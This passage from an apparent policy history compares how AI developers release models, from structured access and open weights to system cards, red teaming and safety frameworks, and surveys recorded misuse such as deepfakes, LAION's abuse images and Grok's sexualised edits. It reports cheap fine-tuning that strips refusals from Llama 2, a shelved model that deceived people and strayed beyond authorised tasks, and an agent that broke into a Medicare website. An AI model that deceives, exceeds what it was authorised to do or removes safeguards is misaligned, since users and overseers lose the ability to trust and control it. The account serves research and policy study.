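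Larger refusals followed in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition software and opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, though it still let organisations use it to find missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft then said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on the subject. Amazon later extended its moratorium indefinitely.

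Research by practitioners had prepared the way for bans on sales to the police. *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, had found errors in products from IBM and Microsoft, and a follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini had found similar errors in Amazon's. But accuracy was only part of the objection to police use. A ban on sales also addresses harm from a product's intended use, which a model card cannot prevent and which OpenAI's list of malicious uses for GPT-2 did not cover.

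Refusing a customer is more precise than withholding a model, and the seller can reverse it. But the seller has to know who the customer is, and refusal works badly if the customer can buy elsewhere. American police could still buy from Clearview AI, which had built its database from billions of photographs on the internet. A company can also return to a market it has left. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a biometrics system with face matching for the British government.

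### Structured access and the gradient of release

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can withhold the weights from everyone, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2, and also refuse particular users, as Microsoft did with the police. OpenAI took this approach in 2020 with GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which customers could use only through an interface.

Toby Shevlane named the approach and gave it a theory in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer decides who may use a model and for what, and people use it without having full access to it. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by altering or reconstructing it. Both are much easier when the model stays on the developer's computers. Developers can advise against a use in a model card or forbid it in a licence, but an interface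 also lets them refuse requests and close accounts.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman objected to treating release as a choice between open and closed. She described a wider scheme of six levels that included structured access. Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2 before she moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still do |
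|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | Google's Imagen | Control everything |
| Staged | More access at each stage | GPT-2 in 2019 | Stop before the next stage |
| Hosted | A website or chat program | Midjourney | Filter requests and remove users |
| Programming interface | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Filter, track and limit requests, and remove users |
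| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B | Choose who may download, and little afterwards |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Almost nothing |

Each step towards openness lets outsiders study a model more thoroughly but reduces the developer's control over its use. Staged release is an awkward fit among the six levels because it describes a timetable, while the other five describe an amount of access. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, for example, but each version was downloadable as soon as it came out.

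Solaiman treated the choice of users as a separate question. A developer can open any of the middle levels to everyone or only to approved people. Approval works fairly well for an interface, because the developer can withdraw it, but badly for downloads, because researchers share files with colleagues and one careless or defiant person can leak them.

Her examples from 2018 to 2022 show language models becoming more closed after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies did not release most of the more powerful ones. Caution may explain some of this, but so may money, because a company that charges for access has a reason to withhold the weights whether or not they are dangerous.

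Structured access also weakens outside scrutiny. The company decides which researchers get access and how much they see, and it can change the model while they are studying it. Humanities scholars complained that moving language models behind interfaces made the models seem more mysterious than they were. The protection is also incomplete, because some attacks require only the ability to send the model questions.

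In 2025 Solaiman and colleagues argued that even the six levels leave out whether people can use what a developer releases. They added the cost of running a model, the skill it requires, and how useful it is for a given language or task. Whether a model is open is a poor guide to who can afford it. In early 2025, a million tokens of output cost $1.10 from DeepSeek's V3, whose weights were public, and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights were not. But the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which also had public weights, cost about $16, slightly more than Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

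### The dispute over open weights

The argument grew much more heated when open models became good enough for ordinary people to want them. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman. Anyone running the program on their own computer could turn off its filter for sexual images.

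In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk. In July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. It had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but that autumn the research group Palisade showed that fine-tuning could remove the refusals from one of them for less than $200, without making the model noticeably worse at other things.

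Those who wanted limits reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.
2. People can cheaply remove the safety training from an open model.
3. Developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it, and later users may find ways to make it more capable.
4. A developer who publishes a dangerous model by mistake therefore cannot correct the mistake.
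5. Developers should therefore test the most capable models first, and keep back the weights of any that could do severe harm.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the best-known case of this kind. It acknowledged that open software has done much good and that most AI models should probably stay open, but predicted that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. For those, it recommended pursuing the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access and involving the public in decisions about AI.

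The premises about recall and safety training are hard to dispute. Opponents concentrated on whether any open model was yet dangerous enough for the conclusion to matter, a question Kapoor and colleagues tried to answer in their work on marginal risk. In July 2024, an agency of the US Department of Commerce found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended that the government keep monitoring them.

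Supporters of open release feared that a few companies would end up controlling a technology that everyone depends on. They also argued that secrecy is bad for safety. Computer security researchers have spent decades disputing the idea that hiding how a system works will protect it. Outsiders could inspect training data for Stable Diffusion, for example, because it came from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the collection and found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have searched those companies' private training data in the same way.

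Publishing weights would not have been enough for that search, because the researchers needed the dataset. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argued more broadly in *Open (For Business)* that although openness can make systems easier to inspect, reuse and extend, it does not spread power very far. Training a large model still takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and labour, which a handful of companies control. Those companies also gain when outsiders improve their software for free, and they can use the language of openness to argue against regulation. Meta called Llama 2 open source, for instance, but its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

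Although Widder, West and Whittaker wanted to restrain the largest companies and Seger and colleagues wanted to restrain the most dangerous models, both papers undermine the claim that publishing weights will by itself put AI under democratic control. Someone who rejects that claim could still support open weights to promote research or competition.

The two communities did not take opposite sides in this dispute. Black and colleagues at EleutherAI favoured open weights to support safety research. By 2024 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed some proposals to license AI development or make large open models harder to release, arguing that governments rarely give up powers they acquire. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter for its "sci-fi worries", also defended open models. But David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, argued in IEEE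 Spectrum in January 2024 that open models were uniquely dangerous, largely because of disinformation and sexual deepfakes. He shared the safety community's conclusion but based it on harms that practitioners had documented for years.

Some people from the two sides also worked together. Researchers from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open models, wrote the 2025 study of access with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction.

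### Releases since 2025

Leading laboratories have since published more weights, while keeping their most capable models behind interfaces. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI released it all at once, but first fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. This tested the risk of misuse much more directly than asking readers whether a news story seemed credible, and it answered Clark's complaint about the lack of experiments in 2019.

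Nvidia and Google have also continued to publish models. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under an ordinary open-source licence, without the use restrictions on earlier Gemma models. Meta moved the other way. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

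For some of the most capable models, developers have gone back to choosing their users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software. OpenAI's plan for "trusted access" in biology follows the same logic. Defenders get a head start, as they do when a researcher reports a software flaw privately, but the developer still decides who counts as a defender. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2019 objection to the comparison with private reporting has less force here, because these defenders have something they can patch.

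In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised, so the decision had little to do with malicious users. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

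OpenAI worried that dishonest people would misuse GPT-2 even if it worked as intended. Its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was how the model itself would behave, even when its users were honest, so identity checks or a stricter licence would not have solved the problem. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't remove the danger if its developer keeps using it. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was running inside OpenAI, so restricting customer access would not have stopped it.

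## Impact statements, red teaming and system cards

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, required every author to write something about the consequences of their work. It received more than 9,400 papers that year, so its organisers could not consider each one as OpenAI had considered a single model, spending nine months deciding what to do with it. In the next few years conferences and companies adopted several more procedures that dealt with biased software and malicious users in the same document.

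### A paragraph from every author

The NeurIPS chairs wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The safety community had focused on nefarious uses in 2018, while the consequences of failure, such as wrong answers from a medical program, were closer to what worried data ethics practitioners. Authors had to discuss the good and bad effects of their work in a "broader impact" section, which did not count towards the page limit. If their work was very theoretical, they could write that the section was not applicable.

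*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The opt-out rate was about 10% overall, ranging from 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning to 25% for papers on theory. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times, compared with 403 for "privacy" and 641 for "bias" and "biases" together. These counts are crude, because "bias" is also a technical term in statistics and an author can describe a fraudster without using the word "malicious". Still, they suggest that researchers thought of the practitioners' concerns more readily.

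The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and the paper credited both the people who analysed threats and those who analysed fairness. Few authors put in that much work, and in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on their statement.

Researchers could also mention misuse as a way to avoid thinking about their own part in it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of the papers before the conference. It found researchers who assumed that only users have bad intentions, and who blamed malicious users or careless engineers instead of asking what their own method made easier. One paper stated that its effects depended on "the motivation of the users". Boyarskaya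 and colleagues gave an example that this attitude would miss, because nobody involved needed to have a bad motive. Developers made general-purpose software to judge whether product reviews were favourable, and other people later used such software to predict who was suicidal.

### The checklist that replaced it

The compulsory statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the new chairs, replaced it with a checklist that drew partly on datasheets and model cards. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. One question was whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society. The suggested examples grouped "malicious or unintended uses" together, much as DrivenData's checklist does, and also included environmental impact, fairness, privacy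 and security. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The ethics guidelines that NeurIPS (2021) published alongside the checklist also covered personal data and bias against protected groups.

Most authors stopped discussing social impact once doing so became optional. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such a discussion in 32.9% of the 2021 papers, down from about 90% the year before. Of the 231 discussions it examined closely, 14% mentioned malicious users and 18% mentioned problems from applying a method in the wrong setting or to the wrong task. Authors repeatedly named the same few misuses, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though one paper mentioned biochemical weapons.

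Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five papers had carried one out. Some proposals were very vague. One paper warned that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them, and said people should ensure nobody could use it for harmful purposes, but did not explain who should do this or how.

Ethics reviewers examined papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. They could not reject a paper, but in extreme cases the chairs could do so on ethical grounds. Of the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues could read, about half recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem more fully, and 27% recommended steps to reduce a problem. One reviewer saw no reason to reject a paper on image generators, because the risk of malicious use was not particular to that type of generator, which was the argument Shevlane and Dafoe had wanted to rule out.

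Under later guidance, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors should mention a harmful application if their work leads directly to it. A paper on improving image generators might mention deepfakes, while one on a faster way to train any neural network need not. This reduces boilerplate, but it also means that nobody has to discuss how the most general methods could be misused.

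ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing system for language-processing research, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. The questions remain in use, although authors do not always answer them as intended. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) answers "NA" to the question on social impact and justifies its compliance with the code of ethics partly on the grounds that writing the paper harmed nothing.

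### Advice on publication

The Partnership on AI consulted researchers about publication for two years and made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It advised researchers to report more about their work and routinely discuss its consequences. Heads of research groups should review those consequences earlier and praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The advice covers accidents, inappropriate applications and malicious use.

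The Partnership on AI recognised that all work improving face recognition carries the same risk of aiding surveillance, and that hundreds of identical paragraphs about it would be useless. It suggested that authors discuss the risk their own paper adds and cite a fuller discussion for the rest. Kapoor and colleagues later used the same idea, marginal risk, to assess open models.

Another suggestion was to report how much computing power a project had used. This figure helps people estimate the environmental impact of training, a common complaint among critics of large models, and how much an attacker would have to spend to build something similar. The two communities could therefore support the same rule for different reasons.

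Data ethics practitioners and AI safety researchers have less reason to agree about how much to publish. Telling hospitals that a diagnostic program fails on children protects patients and is of little use to criminals, but a detailed account of how to misuse a model may give criminals ideas. Some researchers raised this worry with the Partnership on AI.

### From model card to system card

OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 as part of its response to bias, and discussed misuse separately in its report on the release. The card names researchers as the main intended users and lists writing assistance, art and entertainment as likely secondary uses. In it, OpenAI also warned against uses that require true statements, because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Hugging Face quotes both passages on its page for the model.

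OpenAI wrote a 60-page *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. A system card covers a model and the filters, usage rules and monitoring around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than three times as long.

| Subject | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Main and secondary uses | Left mostly to usage rules | Left mostly to usage rules |
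| Unsuitable use | Anything that needs true text; products that deal with people, unless the deployer has studied bias | High-risk government decisions; legal or health advice | Left mostly to usage rules |
| Training data | Web pages linked from Reddit, with a list of the 1,000 commonest sites | A sentence or two | A short description of the kinds of source |
| Differences between groups | A warning, and a brief comparison of bias in two model sizes | Discussion and examples of bias | Scores on tests of stereotyping and political even-handedness |
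| Dangerous capabilities | None | Weapons, hacking, and whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and automated AI research |
| The model's own conduct | None | A few early tests | Long sections on deception, sabotage and related behaviour |

The warning about unsuitable uses has survived best of the earlier fields, but companies have mostly moved it into rules that customers must accept. The biggest additions cover what an attacker could do with the model and what the model might do on its own.

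Published information about training data shrank the most. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had assembled the data, citing both competition and safety. Data ethics practitioners had been asking for such details since *Datasheets for Datasets*. A company could now present withholding them as responsible, and outsiders could not tell how much of the motive was commercial.

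The results for different groups of people also became less informative. The smile detector's card had shown which age and gender groups the program misjudged. The main stereotype test in Anthropic's card was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In a typical question, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that passes has avoided a stereotype about old people, but it might still give worse answers *to* old people, or to people who write in a dialect.

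Measuring a general-purpose model's performance for each group of users is hard but possible. OpenAI's technical report compared GPT-4's scores on the same exam questions in 26 languages, and a developer could compare scores across dialects in the same way.

### Attacks on insults and attacks on safeguards

Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so they can be fixed, came to AI from the armed forces and computer security. Brundage and colleagues recommended it in 2018, and people concerned about software that produces offensive language soon used it too. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which paid participants tried to make a chatbot produce unsafe replies, so that its developers could train it to respond more safely.

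Dinan and colleagues mostly used "unsafe" to mean harmful to the person chatting, as when a chatbot insults people, agrees with hateful remarks or gives dangerous advice. In one example, someone taking the painkiller OxyContin asks Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they can have that night. Siri sets an alarm, and the person concludes that drinking is fine until it goes off. A tester who imitates such users can find the fault before they do, even though nobody in the conversation is an attacker.

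Anthropic used the method on a larger scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies, which ranged from offensive language to help with crimes. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4. Their fields included fairness, law and education as well as biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, so one exercise now included concerns from both communities.

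In August 2023 more than 2,200 people attacked eight companies' models at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. One of the organisers was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. Among other things, participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number and to make models produce discriminatory output. Opening the exercise to the public suited practitioners, who had long complained that companies did not consult the people their products affected. The safety community could not open tests involving biological weapons to the public in the same way, because the results of a successful attack might be dangerous to publish.

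Red teaming also finds some harms more easily than others. A tester who gets usable instructions for a weapon once has shown that the safeguard failed, but discrimination is often invisible in a single conversation. If a model recommends 50% of applicants with one set of names for interview and 46% of equally good applicants with another, each answer looks reasonable on its own. A tester would find the difference only by submitting thousands of matched applications. This is an audit, the same method that *Gender Shades* used on face analysis. A company that reports a large red-teaming exercise may therefore know little about its model's ordinary replies, even if it has learned a good deal about the worst ones.

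### Which findings stop a release

A frontier safety framework commits a developer to act on some of the results that a system card reports. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance and tests for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must add specified safeguards or stop. One capability named in the framework Anthropic used in 2025 was giving significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education.

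According to Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, the companies' frameworks converge on these weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discriminatory harm. Under those frameworks, a model could work much worse for black users, or put them at a disadvantage in hiring or housing, without activating any safeguard. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions among the frameworks covered by the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

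Silva and Oduro regard the omission as a judgement about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The companies can reply that thresholds are meant for a different kind of harm. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it limited its tracked categories to plausible, measurable, severe and new risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. One terrorist attack with an engineered virus could kill thousands of people before anybody corrected the model. Discrimination usually builds up over many decisions, and a company can find it and retrain the model. The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The companies could argue that discrimination likewise belongs with ordinary testing, usage rules and the law.

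A threshold for bias would also be difficult to set. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, ask "How fair is fair enough?" Every large model shows some bias on some test, so a rule against releasing models with any bias would block every large model.

The reply explains why discrimination should not trigger the same response as a weapon, but it is less convincing as a reason for having no trigger at all. American employment regulators have long used a rough threshold, treating a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. A tool that recommends 50% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and would fail. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every employer's use of it, but could run a standard hiring test and investigate a result like that.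 A trigger can lead to a review instead of a halt, as it can in NVIDIA's framework.

Usage rules are also a weak substitute because they bind the customer rather than the developer. Forbidding customers to use a biased model for hiring may prevent some harm, but it does not require the developer to fix the model. A framework does bind the developer, although the developer can rewrite it.

### Shared forms and separate priorities

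By 2023 both communities expected developers to look for harm before publication, write down what they found and let outsiders try to prove them wrong. In 2017 few developers had done any of this in public. But the communities agreed mostly on procedure, and not on which findings should change a decision. If a developer found that its model was biased in hiring and also gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the system card could include both findings, but most frameworks would require the developer to act only on the second.

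Ethics boards had a similar history. Schuett and colleagues took an institution associated with corporate ethics and designed it to reduce risks from accidents and misuse, focusing mainly on threats to large numbers of lives. Their board could commission a red team, advise on staged release or help whistleblowers. Data ethics practitioners would also find these powers useful, but they might want the board to use them on different cases.

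In one such case, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. They objected to a harmful intended use, and no capability test would have settled their objection.

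## What recorded misuse shows each community missed

No one has a complete count of AI misuse. Journalists, security firms, campaigners and AI companies each count the cases they can see, so a kind of misuse may look rare because few people do it, because its victims keep quiet, or because an army keeps it secret. Several counts are still reliable enough to test what the two communities expected.

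### What people used deepfakes for

In the summer of 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, tried to count the deepfake videos on the public internet. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported 14,678, up from 7,964 in December 2018. About 96% were pornographic, and every face in the pornographic videos Deeptrace analysed was a woman's.

The researchers counted every video on nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography and searched ten mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube, where the same search mostly finds videos about deepfakes, they counted only channels that specialised in making them. They probably missed some jokes and political clips on ordinary channels, but pornography would fall below half of the total only if they had missed more than 13,000 such videos. The main finding, that most deepfakes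 were pornographic, therefore holds for public videos.

Their figure that 99% of the women worked in entertainment is much less reliable. The researchers took names from the videos' titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. That method would rarely identify somebody's former girlfriend, and a video of her might never reach a public site.

Private individuals were at risk. In June 2019 a program called DeepNude went on sale that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It did not work on men, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. They withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought more visitors than their servers could handle, but other people kept distributing copies. DrivenData's checklist question about unintended uses would not have covered this misuse, because the developers intended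 the program to make fake nudes of women.

Deeptrace also looked for political damage. In its two main cases, from Gabon and Malaysia, experts found no sign of manipulation in the videos. Gabon's president had had a stroke and been out of sight for months when his government released a New Year's address in which he looked odd. Some people called it a deepfake, and soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited his appearance. In the United States, a video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk reached millions of viewers in 2019, and its maker had only slowed it down.

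Henry Ajder of Deeptrace complained to Tech Times (2019) that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" and that people were forgetting pornography. This is a fair criticism of the 2018 report on malicious use, in which Brundage and colleagues treated face-swapped pornography mainly as a threat to trust. The Gabon case suggests they were right about trust, but their forecast pointed towards defences such as detectors and authentication, which protect viewers from being fooled and do little for the women depicted.

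### The datasheet that LAION completed

In 2022, the non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned links to images, with sponsorship from Hugging Face and Stability AI. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in the collection.

LAION had already filled in a datasheet, the kind of documentation that might seem the obvious remedy. In an appendix to *LAION-5B* (2022), its researchers answered more than 40 questions, many of them frankly. They wrote that the dataset was known to contain sexually explicit and abusive material, and that they had mostly tagged this material rather than removing it so that safety researchers could study it. They warned against using the dataset as it stood for production models, and against using it for military or surveillance tasks. They also reported that NeurIPS ethics reviewers had found no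 serious ethical issues.

LAION's researchers did not mention the abuse images in the datasheet because they did not know about them, and looking through samples would almost certainly not have helped. The observatory found about 3,200 suspected images. Inspecting 10,000 images at random would have given roughly a 0.5% chance of seeing one of them, or about 5% if the true number were ten times higher.

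*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes methods that did work for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at them. He also searched for images similar to those he had found. Child protection organisations confirmed about a third of the suspected images. According to Fortune (2023), he started after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the captions.

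The total is probably too low. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel examined about 32 million entries, which is around half a percent of the collection. Multiplying his result by 200 to estimate the full count would be a mistake, because he was searching for abuse images, not sampling at random.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking against lists of known illegal images. A datasheet question about such a check might therefore have caught the problem. The existing question was whether data might be offensive or cause anxiety "if viewed directly", which concerns harm to the viewer, although the gravest wrong here was to the child in the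 image.

Practitioners came closer when they audited data themselves. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had found pornography and images of rape in LAION's earlier, smaller collection. LAION responded by improving its tags. It had two years' warning that such material was getting through, but no warning that some of it showed children.

The safety community's threat models were no better suited to the problem. The 2018 report discussed data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in training data. LAION's software, however, collected links to these images from the web, including from mainstream social media, and nobody had planted them to sabotage a model.

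LAION put the collection back online in 2024 with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports. Removing the links was worth doing for the children in the pictures, but it does not stop people from making new abuse images. Before Thiel's discovery, researchers had thought that image generators made such images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). A model trained on the cleaned collection might still be able to do that.

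### Eleven days of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

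The *New York Times* reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, both estimated how many of the images were sexual. So did *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

| Who counted | Method | Result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked some of the results | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women | Leaves out sexualised images of men |
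| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised | Includes people in swimwear |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger | An AI model judged the ages |

The results differ mainly because the groups counted different things. None of these figures measures how many of the people pictured had agreed to the images, since no one can tell that from an image alone. Some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves.

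The center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 over 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives this as a minimum, but it is closer to the midpoint of the range consistent with the sample, which by the usual formula is about 19,000 to 28,000. Some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

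Forecasts about deception didn't help here because hardly anybody was deceived. The pictures appeared under the chatbot's own name, often directly below the request. Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk was a better guide. They had judged in early 2024 that open image models added considerably to this kind of abuse. But Grok, unlike an open model on a private computer, ran on xAI's machines, so the company had all the controls that structured access provides.

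These controls worked when the company used them. On 8 January it restricted image generation on X to paying customers, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later it stopped the account from showing real people in revealing clothes, although Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. A simple filter might have prevented much of the abuse from the start, because more than half of the requests collected for the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* were similar or repeated, and many were nearly identical. Structured access gives a developer the means to prevent misuse, but the company must choose to use them.

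Formal risk assessment, which practitioners had long wanted from companies, did not help either. European law requires X to report every year on the risks of its services. According to Vergnolle, none of its three reports assessed Grok, and one classified the spread of child abuse images on the platform as a "low risk item". She adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025. She argues for tougher enforcement, and the European Commission's investigation was still open when she wrote her article. An EU ban on AI tools for digitally undressing people took effect that same week, in December 2026. A ban suits this case better than a risk report because it does not rely on the company to recognise that its own product is dangerous.

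### Fraud, elections and cheap content

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole range of deliberate misuse. It collects 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and records how people used AI in each and what they seemed to want.

| Apparent goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Influencing opinion | 26.5% |
| Making money, for example from mass-produced books or sexual images | 20.5% |
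| Scams and fraud | 18.1% |
| Research, mostly demonstrations of weaknesses in AI systems | 14.9% |
| Harassment | 6.4% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 1.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 1.2% |

The shares are calculated from 249 uses of particular tactics, and one case could involve several. The remaining uses were for other or unclear goals.

Most of this misuse took little skill. Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using AI's ordinary abilities, such as imitating a voice, rather than attacking an AI system. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research, and one of those involved a tool that artists use to stop companies from training on their work. This supports Jack Clark's later view that OpenAI had worried too much about highly skilled opponents.

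The forecast of fraud by impersonation held up well. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate several of an employee's colleagues on a video call and persuaded him to transfer $25 million. The earliest evidence was weaker than people often assume. In 2019, a British energy company lost $243,000 to a caller who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The case became a standard example of voice cloning, but Ajder and colleagues noted that nobody had released a recording or other proof that the voice was synthetic.

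A tally of news reports cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. Reporters like stories about famous people, and a company that has lost money may not disclose it. Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google, acknowledged that they would miss covert operations and less noticeable harms. They also defined misuse as deliberate, so they excluded unintended biased or false output. Their figures therefore cannot show whether deliberate misuse does more harm than the failures that worried data ethics practitioners.

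Some of the recorded cases fit neither community's account of misuse. People flooded Amazon with AI-written books, a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign published invented good news about her, and activists recreated the voices of children killed in school shootings to lobby for gun control. Many such uses broke none of the tools' rules, and the people behind them often meant no harm to anyone in particular. Any damage comes from thousands of people doing the same thing, which makes it hard to know what to trust.

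Political deception was the largest category, as safety researchers might have expected, but it is less clear how much difference AI made. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined WIRED magazine's collection of AI uses in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made something similar to each deceptive case without AI for a modest sum, often a few hundred dollars. The slowed-down video of Pelosi had already shown that a fake can succeed with little technology.

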